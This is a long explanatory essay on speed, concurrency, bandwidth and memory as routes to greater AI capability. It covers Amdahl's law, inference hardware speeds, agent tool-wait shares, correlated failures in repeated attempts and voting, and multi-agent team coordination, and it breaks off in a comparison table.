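# Speed, memory, bandwidth and concurrency as routes to greater intelligence: whether the gains compound and what competition makes them worth

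## Four routes to more thinking and two kinds of compounding

Developers can make an AI system more capable by improving its method of thinking or by letting it do more with the method it has. The four routes to doing more are speed (thinking faster), concurrency (running more copies), bandwidth (exchanging more information with the world and among copies) and memory (holding and keeping more of what it learns). All four can be increased much further in a computer program than in a brain, because engineers can move a program to a faster chip, copy it or add storage. Researchers disagree about how far these gains build on one another and what they are worth once competitors have them too.

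Speed is the number of sequential steps of thought a system completes per second, where each step needs the result of the one before. A language model writes in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the usual unit is tokens per second in a single stream. A provider can generate each stream faster if it accepts a higher cost per token, within limits set by arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (Erdil, 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*).

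Concurrency is the number of copies or processes working at the same time. It is easy to confuse with speed, because both produce more thinking per hour. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the difference with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

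Bandwidth is the rate at which information passes into a system, out of it, or between its parts and copies. Engineers measure it in bits per second or, for a language model, in tokens read per second. Memory comes in two forms. Working memory is the information a system can hold and use at once. For a language model, this is the text in its context window, measured in tokens. Long-term memory is the information a system keeps and can retrieve later, measured in bytes.

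Speed, concurrency, bandwidth and memory all have counterparts in a bakery. A baker who works twice as fast adds speed, and hiring nine more bakers adds concurrency. The hatch through which orders and flour come in and cakes go out is the bakery's bandwidth. The counter, which holds the work in hand, is its working memory, and the shelf of recipe books is its long-term memory. A better recipe is a different kind of improvement, because it changes what each hour of baking yields even if the bakers, hatch, counter and shelf stay the same.

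Speed mainly improves latency, the time one piece of work takes, while concurrency mainly improves throughput, the amount of work finished per unit of time. On a given set of chips there is a trade-off between the two, because a chip produces the most tokens in total when it serves many users at once, and each user's stream is then slower. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes InferenceMax, an AI hardware benchmark that reports tokens per second for each user and for each chip separately.

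### Where the list comes from

Lists of this kind predate today's language models. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveyed the advantages that AI programs and digital copies of human brains might have over human minds. He sorted them into hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and added a fourth category for the handicaps of human reasoning. Under hardware, he distinguished serial power, which lets a mind think faster, from parallel power, which lets it pursue more trains of thought at once.

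Bostrom listed ten advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), five of hardware and five of software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage in full. He gave figures for several of them. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at roughly two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information. These figures compare components, so a chip whose parts switch ten million times faster than neurons does not necessarily think ten million times faster.

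The newest list comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* examines how AI might develop from roughly median human ability to a level beyond large organisations of human experts. For their table of six advantages of digital intelligence, they chose properties that grow as computers get faster or more numerous.

| | Sotala | Bostrom, via AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
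|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Serial processing power | Speed of computational elements | Internal processing speed (sequential depth) |
| Concurrency | Parallel processing power; copyability | Number of computational elements; duplicability | Internal processing speed (parallel breadth); lossless replication |
| Bandwidth | Superior communication; transfer of skills | Internal communication speed; extra sensors; memory sharing | Input and output speed; sharing of learning experiences |
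| Memory | Increased memory | Storage capacity | Working memory capacity and memorization |
| Outside the four | Better algorithms; new mental modules; modifiable motivation; perfect co-operation; freedom from human biases | Reliability and lifespan; editability; goal coordination; new modules, modalities and algorithms | Substrate independence |

The items in the bottom row help in different ways. Better algorithms, new modules and freedom from bias improve the method of thinking. Reliability and steady motivation add working hours. Perfect co-operation and shared goals add no thinking themselves, but they affect how much of the copies' work is wasted in conflict, and so how much concurrency is worth. Editability and substrate independence (the ability to move from one computer to another) make further improvements easier to install.

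Some items are hard to classify. Sharing memories or skills uses bandwidth to fill long-term memory, so it could go in either row. The number of computational elements is harder to place, because a bigger brain may also think better. Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species, and infers that more parallel power could make a mind generally more intelligent. The distinction is somewhat clearer for AI systems. Training a larger model changes what each step of thought accomplishes, so it belongs with better methods. Running more instances of an existing model does not make that model smarter, as Genewein and colleagues note, though the instances could form an organisation that is collectively far more capable than any one of them.

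Bostrom also drew a coarser division, into three forms of superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Speed corresponds to the first form, concurrency to the second and a better method to the third. Bandwidth and memory have no form of their own. Bostrom thought that the three forms differ in the tasks they can do directly, but that each could eventually build the others, so all three can indirectly do the same tasks.

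### What "compound" can mean

Bostrom's remark about one form building another is a claim about compounding, and writers on AI use that word for two different things.

In one sense, gains compound when they multiply one another at a given moment. If each copy of a system thinks twice as fast and three times as many copies run, the fleet completes six times as many steps per second. Whether it also produces six times as many useful results depends on the work.

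In the other sense, a gain compounds when it makes the next gain come sooner. Sotala describes a "speed explosion" of this type, in which digital researchers design faster computers, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner, until they hit a bottleneck such as the time needed to build the machines. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, study the broader case in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems. Formal growth models are the way to work out when such a loop accelerates and when it dies out.

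Either kind of compounding can occur without the other. A bakery with faster ovens and more bakers multiplies its output, but the extra cakes don't help it build better ovens. A toolmaker who improves only one tool has no second gain to multiply it by, but that tool may help him make a better one sooner. Much writing on AI uses "compound" in both senses without distinguishing them. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors together and say that they "compound each other", and elsewhere they speak of a "compounding effect" when progress on one path to superintelligence boosts progress on another. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that "even small advantages can compound extremely quickly", which could mean either. Evidence that would settle one claim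 does little to settle the other, because testing the first requires measuring how performance on a task responds to several inputs, while testing the second requires measuring how research results affect further research.

Neither sense of compounding covers what a gain is worth when competitors gain too. Sotala calculates that a mind 10% faster than its rival gets more than an extra month of thinking each year, and concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. His conclusion depends on the rival staying slow. If both become 10% faster, each still gets more done, but the gain loses its positional value, the part that came from being ahead. Genewein and colleagues see the same pattern in cyber-defence, where cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use far more of it. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, argue that strong superiority on one or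 two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder prevails.

### Effective compute

The most common multiplication in this field produces effective compute. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train or run a system, and better software needs less of it to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute, for training, as physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If new software needs only a third of the arithmetic, a thousand chips can do the work that three thousand did before. Developers can use effective compute for any of the four routes, or to train a better model.

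Genewein and colleagues put the yearly growth factors at about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for software efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would give a factor of ten billion. In principle, that is enough to run more instances than there are people for each AI instance that can run today. The software factor is the least certain of the three. An Epoch AI newsletter post gives its writer's personal best guess, not the organisation's estimate, as about 10 a year for all of training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

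A deeper problem is that the factors may not multiply at all. The simple product holds only if a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, a condition that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states explicitly. The best direct test suggests that this condition fails. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. In figures that Epoch AI draws from the paper, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. Two innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains (counted in logarithms) that the paper estimates for 2017 to 2023. Those estimates extrapolate from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so the exact share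 is not very reliable. If the pattern holds, though, part of what looks like software progress came from larger training runs and would slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Counting only arithmetic also misses the routes that depend on other hardware. In November 2026 Epoch AI began rating chips for running AI by their memory and the communication between them, as well as their arithmetic. On the new measure, capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone had grown 2.6-fold.

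### Amdahl's law

More effective compute need not finish a given job much sooner, because some of the job may not speed up at all. The rule for this bears the name of the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the part someone accelerates, and *s* the factor by which that part speeds up. The whole job then runs faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80% of a job runs ten times faster, that part takes 0.08 of the job's original time, while the other 20% still takes 0.2. The whole job then takes 0.28 of its original time, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the other 20% would limit the speedup to 5.

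The formula applies to both speed and concurrency, but *p* means something different in each case. For faster thinking, *p* is the share of the job spent thinking rather than waiting for an experiment or a signature. For more copies, it is the share that can be split among them. Amdahl (1967) was writing about splitting work, and his paper contains no equations. He observed that data-management housekeeping took up 40% of the instructions computers executed, that engineers might halve this share but could hardly cut it by two thirds, and that it looked inherently sequential. He concluded that parallel machines could reach at most five to seven times the sequential rate.

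Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team was given a coding job of twenty subtasks, divided among the agents in advance. Under the law, five agents can speed up a job by at most 3.6 times when 90% of the work can run in parallel, and by at most 1.2 times when 20% can. In the tests, highly parallel jobs gained most from extra agents and highly serial ones gained almost nothing. Even on the parallel jobs, the teams overall fell short of the maximum, mainly because of two of the three models.

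The rule extends to jobs whose parts speed up by different amounts. Dividing each part's share of the original time by its own speedup and adding the results gives the new time as a fraction of the old, and the overall speedup is the reciprocal of that fraction. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives this form and identifies it as a weighted harmonic mean, an average dominated by the parts that speed up least. If a research task is half reasoning, 30% reading and 20% waiting for a laboratory, making the reasoning ten times faster and the reading five times faster makes the whole task 3.2 times faster. Making the reasoning a hundred times faster instead raises that only to 3.8.

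Real workflows can gain less than the formula predicts. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design and calculates that if drafting takes a fifth of the time, a drafting tool twenty times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. If the draft would have waited for a scheduled review anyway, the faster tool saves no time.

They can also do better, because the law assumes a job of fixed size. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who replied in 1988 that in practice the parallel part of a problem grows as people add data, while the serial part stays about the same. More processors may not finish the old problem much sooner, but they can solve a larger or more detailed one.

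## Speed of thought

The case for very fast machine minds usually starts by comparing components. Processors cycle ten million times faster than neurons fire, and people often conclude that a machine could think a million times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more carefully on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It. They say that even if neurons fire no more than a hundred times a second and the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, a digital brain would still think 10,000 times faster than a human one. They offer this as a point about what physics allows, not as a forecast for any particular machine.

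### Clock rate and thinking speed

A chip's clock rate is the pace of its smallest operations, and one step of thought takes many of them. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the figures for the A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 clock ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and even the smallest such multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A language model might have 100 layers, each with two multiplications that must happen one after the other. Each token would then take about 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks, which is a rate of 50 tokens a second.

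The firing rate of neurons is misleading too, because billions of neurons work at once. The same post puts the brain's capacity at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, enough to run a language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

In the comments below the post, an engineer who works on AI chips defends the million-fold figure for a different kind of machine, in which every connection in a network has its own multiplying circuit. Signals could then pass through the layers at close to the clock rate. A model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100, a more recent GPU. Another participant objects that light takes too long to cross so large a chip, and the engineer answers that builders would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links. The engineer concedes that slower machines shared between users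 get far more economic value out of the same silicon.

### How a model produces a token

A language model consists of layers of weights, which are numbers set during training. To generate each token, the chips read the weights used for that token from memory. Engineers call these the active weights because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. The layers run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. If the weights are spread over several chips, the chips must also exchange partial results several times per layer. The model then adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

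Memory bandwidth sets the first limit on how fast a model generates tokens. If the active weights fill 100 gigabytes and a chip reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second, reading the weights once takes 12.5 milliseconds. A stream that needs one reading per token therefore cannot exceed 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Many users can share each reading, which makes tokens cheaper but does not speed up any single stream.

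Spreading the weights over more chips shortens the reading, because each chip reads only its own share, but it adds delay in communication. Erdil combines the two effects in a simple formula:

time per token = 2 · *L* · *k* · *h* · (√*N* − 1) + *W* / (*N* · *B*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *k* the number of exchanges per layer, *h* the delay of one hop between chips and *N* the number of chips. *W* is the size of the weights and *B* the rate at which each chip reads memory. The square root appears because, with the best way of slicing the weights, each exchange involves about √*N* chips. With 100 layers, four exchanges per layer and a hop of one microsecond, the example works out like this:

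| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 336 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 173 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 12.0 | 83 |

The stream runs fastest on about ten chips, and barely faster on 256 than on one. In practice, engineers would link that many chips in a tree, with shorter delays, so speed would decline more gradually.

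Erdil calculates that the top speed on H100 chips is 966 tokens a second for the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (weights) and 234 for the version with 70 billion. For GPT-4, the calculated top speed is 56 tokens a second, if an outside report of its design is right. When a large model runs on the number of chips that makes it fastest, the time per token falls with the cube root of memory bandwidth and rises with the two-thirds power of the communication delay. Doubling the bandwidth therefore raises the top speed by only about 26%, while halving the delay raises it by about 59%.

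Larger models run more slowly, but the slowdown is less than proportional to their size. Erdil finds that, as a rule of thumb, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times larger runs half as fast. Software can recover some of the lost speed. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, which can double the speed at no extra cost.

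### The fastest services of 2026

GPUs have become much faster at serving single streams. In October 2026 OpenAI offered an Ultrafast mode of GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that this mode generates tokens up to eight times faster than the Standard mode, but gives no absolute speed.

The highest published speeds come from specialised chips that keep the weights beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs another large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras chips. Each chip is an entire silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 21 petabytes a second, according to Cerebras (2026). At that rate, the 100 gigabytes in the example would take about 5 microseconds to read instead of 12.5 milliseconds. Sol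 does not fit on one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer a run of whole layers. Intermediate results then cross between chips only where one wafer's layers end and the next wafer's begin, rather than several times in every layer. Sol still takes at least 1.3 milliseconds per token, so reading the weights is probably no longer the main delay.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX instead spreads a model over many small chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the delay between chips as 350 nanoseconds. Under Erdil's two-thirds rule, cutting this delay from one microsecond to 350 nanoseconds would by itself double the top speed. The start-up Taalas goes further and builds a single model into the silicon, a step towards the engineer's machine with a circuit for every connection.

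| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second in one stream | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Several trillion | Cerebras WSE-3 | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | Over 17,000 | Taalas |

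VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the Kimi result was 6.7 times faster than the best GPU-based cloud service and 23 times faster than the median. That puts the best GPU service at about 146 tokens a second. The Groq figure comes from a private test with one request at a time, which shows the hardware at its best. The next-fastest public service for the same model ran at 870 tokens a second while sharing its machines among customers. Taalas's chip is about 18 times faster than Erdil's ceiling for a model of that size on H100s, but part of the gain comes from storing the weights at lower precision, in 3 and 6 bits each (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*).

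Manufacturers expect models to run faster. Cerebras says its newest system, the CS-4, generates over 1,000 tokens a second on models above ten trillion parameters (Futurum, *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip*, 2026). It aims for up to 5,000 on the largest models in 2027 (Cerebras, *Ultrafast Frontier Inference*, 2026). Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that the technology of 2025 was still far from any physical limit, and that LLMs might one day write large programs in milliseconds.

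Most users get much less than the maximum speed. The 750 tokens a second is up to 14 times Sol's Standard speed, so Standard runs at roughly 54 tokens a second, close to the forum post's estimate for the older A100. Providers have largely used newer hardware to run bigger models and make tokens cheaper.

Even so, models already write far faster than people. One participant in the forum discussion estimates that a quick typist produces about one word a second, while a model running at 50 tokens a second produces about 20. By that conversion, Sol at full speed writes 300 words a second. These figures compare only output, and a person may think of much more than they type.

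### What longer chains of thought buy

A model with 100 layers can pass a result through only 100 layers while producing a single token. Writing out its reasoning gets round this limit, because each new token can build on all the earlier ones. A chain of 10,000 tokens amounts to a million layers in sequence. Generating that chain takes about three minutes at 54 tokens a second and about 13 seconds at 750. A faster system can deliver the same answer sooner or do more reasoning before a deadline.

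Chess is an early example of the second use. In 1997 chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only with orders of magnitude more time to think, according to a comment below *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. IBM's Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but needed a supercomputer.

For language models, performance has tended to rise with the logarithm of thinking time. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, it charted the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition against the computing power used for each answer. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of computing power added about the same number of percentage points. A fourteenfold speedup allows slightly less than four doublings of thinking time, so on this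 curve it would raise accuracy by nearly four equal steps, a useful gain but far less than a fourteenfold improvement. The steps must also shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

Longer thinking also helps only if the model stays on track. The chip engineer in the forum discussion argued that extra serial speed had no value yet, because a model would go badly wrong within minutes. That objection is weaker now because developers often leave coding agents (models that act through software tools) to work for hours or even days, as Cerebras notes. A faster agent saves more time the longer it can work without supervision.

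### A thousandfold gain from hardware alone

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) argued that speed alone could transform science. They assume that someone has already built an AI that can do AI research at a human level. Such a system could become more effective by thinking more deeply or by running faster. Deeper thought might run into limits that nobody understands, but engineers have been speeding up hardware for decades. If its own software proved too difficult to improve, the AI could leave it unchanged and move to a faster machine.

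Loosemore and Goertzel base their figure of a thousand on the brain. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond because evolution was limited to fluid-filled tubes and slow molecular gates. They consider a thousandfold speedup from the same design in silicon a conservative estimate. They see no reason to expect the speed of light to limit a silicon version to just above the brain's speed, since that would require two unrelated limits to coincide. At a thousand times human speed, a thousand years of science might take one year.

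This reasoning suits a machine that copies the brain better than it suits a language model, which already runs on silicon and so can't gain speed by moving to it. A thousandfold gain over Sol's Standard service would mean 54,000 tokens a second. Cerebras's target for 2027, about 5,000 tokens a second, would be roughly a 93-fold gain. The claim looks much less extravagant when the comparison is with people, because at 5,000 tokens a second a model would write about 2,000 words in the time a fast typist writes one.

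It is harder to say how much science would speed up as a result. In 2008 the writer Kevin Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature and reflecting on it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and those on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Simulations run faster than nature, but researchers must check them against the real process, which takes its usual time. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up discovery, perhaps a lot, and disputes only that the results would be instant.

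Loosemore and Goertzel answer the same objection without mentioning Kelly. They found it in a list of possible bottlenecks by the futurist Anders Sandberg. Their first reply is that the length of an experiment depends partly on who designs it. A cleverer researcher might get the same information from a set of tiny, quick experiments instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. Their second reply is another argument from coincidence. Laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that experiments are physically too slow. If research were also at the physical limit on the speed of experiments, it would have reached two independent limits at the same time. More scientists would surely find faster methods, so the physical limit must lie further off.

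The second reply establishes less than they need. It gives good reason to think that experiments could go faster, but none to think they could go a thousand times faster. Suppose thinking takes 90% of a project's time and experiments take 10%. By Amdahl's law, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project just under ten times faster. To make the project a hundred times faster, the experiments would also have to go 11 times faster. Loosemore and Goertzel allow for this, since their figure of a thousand years of science in one year assumes that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor.

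Kelly's objection is strongest for the fields he chose, such as ageing and particle physics. It is weaker in mathematics, where a proof may need no experiment, and in software, where a test may take seconds. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but can still take a long time.

### Waiting for tools, tests and training runs

Researchers have measured how AI agents divide their time between the model's own work and waiting for tools, and the results vary widely. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tool waits took 16% of the time on tasks with business databases, 19% on tasks with web search and 37% on tasks that also required browsing pages. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share at 71% to 98%, depending on the model and the benchmark. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that the model accounted for only 40% to 45% of the time on coding tasks.

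Under Amdahl's law, these shares limit how much faster whole tasks can finish. The table shows the speedup if tokens came eight times faster, as in Astra's Ultrafast mode, and if they came instantly.

| Study and task | Time outside the model | Speedup with tokens 8 times faster | Speedup with instant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, lowest share | 2% | 7.0 | 50 |
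| *SPORK*, business databases | 16% | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| *SPORK*, web search | 19% | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, highest share | 29% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| *SPORK*, web search and browsing | 37% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| *AgentCgroup*, coding | 55–60% | 1.5–1.6 | 1.7–1.8 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. *AgentCgroup* includes start-up time for the agent and its workspace, which took 31% to 48% of the total. Tools took 20% to 35% of the remaining time, similar to the shares in the other studies. Engineers can shorten the start-up, so the bottom row reflects current practice more than any lasting limit.

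The waits are also very uneven. *TraceLab* (2026) finds that tool calls by coding agents last 16.8 seconds on average. For agents running on Anthropic's Claude, under 5% of calls lasted more than a minute, but those calls accounted for 92% of the time spent on tools. In *AgentCgroup*, running tests took the largest share of the time spent on typed commands, at 73% with one model and 44% with another. Speeding up the tests could therefore save such an agent more time than speeding up the model.

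Cerebras measured the speedup on whole tasks. On a sample from GDPval, a set of professional assignments in fields such as law and finance, Sol finished 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode than on the standard service. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test that requires little besides thinking, it finished 6.9 times faster. Both results are well below the advertised fourteenfold speedup, even though they come from a company that sells speed. If tokens were generated 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks went to something other than generating them. Even instant token generation would then make those tasks only about 8.7 times faster.

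These shares change as the model gets faster, because waiting then takes up more of the total time. An agent that spends 19% of its time on web searches would spend 65% on them if it generated tokens eight times faster.

Research tasks tend to involve the longest waits. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed ten agent applications and found that work outside the model dominated the running time. Coding tasks often took more than ten minutes, and tasks for an automated research agent could take several hours. OpenAI says that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast it sees them fitting several rounds into a working day. That is possible when the model spent most of the night generating tokens, but not when the night went to training a new model, which faster token generation does not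 speed up.

Suppose an AI researcher spends two hours planning and coding an experiment and then waits eight hours for a training run. Thinking 14 times faster would cut the cycle from ten hours to about 8.1, and thinking instantly would cut it to eight. If the researcher used some of the extra thought to design a run half as long that answered the same question, the cycle would fall to about 4.1 hours, four of them still spent waiting for the run. Most of that saving would come from the better experiment, as Loosemore and Goertzel predicted.

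## Many copies at once

Running more copies of a system can help in two ways. Each copy can attempt the whole problem, so that one may succeed where the others fail, or the copies can divide the problem among themselves. Repeated attempts need almost no coordination, but they help only if the copies don't all fail together and someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Dividing the work takes more coordination, and it saves time only if the parts can be done at the same time.

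### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, the chance that a hundred independent attempts all fail is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 13%, so at least one succeeds 87% of the time. The returns diminish, since a second hundred attempts would raise the figure only to 98%. But with enough chips the attempts can all run at once, so a hundred take little longer than one.

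Copies of the same model are not fully independent, because they share the same weights and tend to fail on the same problems. A 2% success rate may be an average over problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of a fifth of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is 2%, but a hundred attempts at each problem would solve only about 20% of them, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

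*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured this effect in 13 small open models. On grade-school mathematics problems, a single attempt was right 34.3% of the time. At least one of 30 attempts was right on only 54.4% of the problems, whereas 30 independent attempts would almost never all fail. The test probably overstates how alike the copies have to be, because the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning and the models ran with fairly little randomness.

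The formula also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. At a 2% success rate, about two right answers and one wrong one will pass on average in a hundred attempts, so an accepted answer is right about two thirds of the time. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right only about one time in six. More attempts produce more candidates without improving those odds. Repeated attempts therefore help most in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. Software tests are less reliable, and a business plan has no comparable test.

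When nobody can check the answers, developers often let the copies vote. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that the majority of a large enough group is almost always right if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent. But as more copies of one model vote, the result becomes more certain to be the answer that model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, voting captured almost none of the potential gain.

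A standard formula from statistics expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of methods for a mathematics competition, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. A hundred would be worth 3.3, and no number could be worth more than 1/*ρ*, or 3.33. In the study, giving each voter a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, did not solve the problem.

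Averaging has the same weakness. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough numerical estimates and found that averaging reduced the error by only about 6%, because copies of a model tended to miss in the same direction. For 57.3% of the questions, at least one of 30 copies came within a factor of ten of the reference answer, but the average did so for only 33.4%.

Using different models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

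### Dividing the work

When copies divide a job, some steps cannot start until others finish. The time the job takes depends on its longest chain of dependent steps, which engineers call the critical path. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, turns this into a measure for training AI agents. A coordinating agent works in stages, and in each stage it can hand tasks to sub-agents that run side by side. The length of the whole job is then

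critical steps = Σ (*S*<sub>main</sub> + max *S*<sub>sub</sub>),

where the sum runs over the stages, *S*<sub>main</sub> is the number of steps the coordinator takes in a stage, and max *S*<sub>sub</sub> is the number its slowest sub-agent takes. If the coordinator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage lasts 41 steps. Splitting the 40-step task into two equal parts would cut the stage to 21 steps. Extra help with the 10-step task would save nothing.

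Communication sets a second limit. A team of *n* workers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten workers have 45 possible conversations and a hundred have 4,950. The computer scientist Fred Brooks used this arithmetic in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* to help explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests the idea on AI agents that build applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight members, then rose as coordination added more tokens than the larger team saved. With a coordinator, a hundred workers need only a hundred links, but everything must pass through one agent.

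The workers' results must also fit together. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the coding-tool company Cursor tested an old and a new version of its agent swarm. Each version had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Planning agents split the job into pieces and worker agents wrote the code.

The old swarm, running on the model Grok 4.5, made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when agents make incompatible changes to the same code. Planners that had no information about each other also built three separate packages for the same query language. Cursor paused that run. The new swarm used the same model but made changes at about a seventieth of the pace. It had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a hidden test suite.

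To achieve this, Cursor required planners to make sure that no two branches of the project decided the same question, and it had agents record their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent settled conflicts between workers, which had tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own. The new swarm also needed less code. With another mix of models, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the new one used 9,908 lines, compared with 64,305 for the old one.

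### Teams against single agents

Cursor's experiment compares two ways of organising a team, but it doesn't show whether a team was necessary, because Cursor did not formally grade a single agent on the same job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Some teams had a coordinator, some let all members talk to one another, and some did both. In a fourth design, the members worked alone and an aggregator joined their outputs. Teams had up to four agents, and each team could use the same total number of reasoning rounds as a single agent.

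The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the relative change with the worst and best team designs.

| Benchmark and task | Single agent | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
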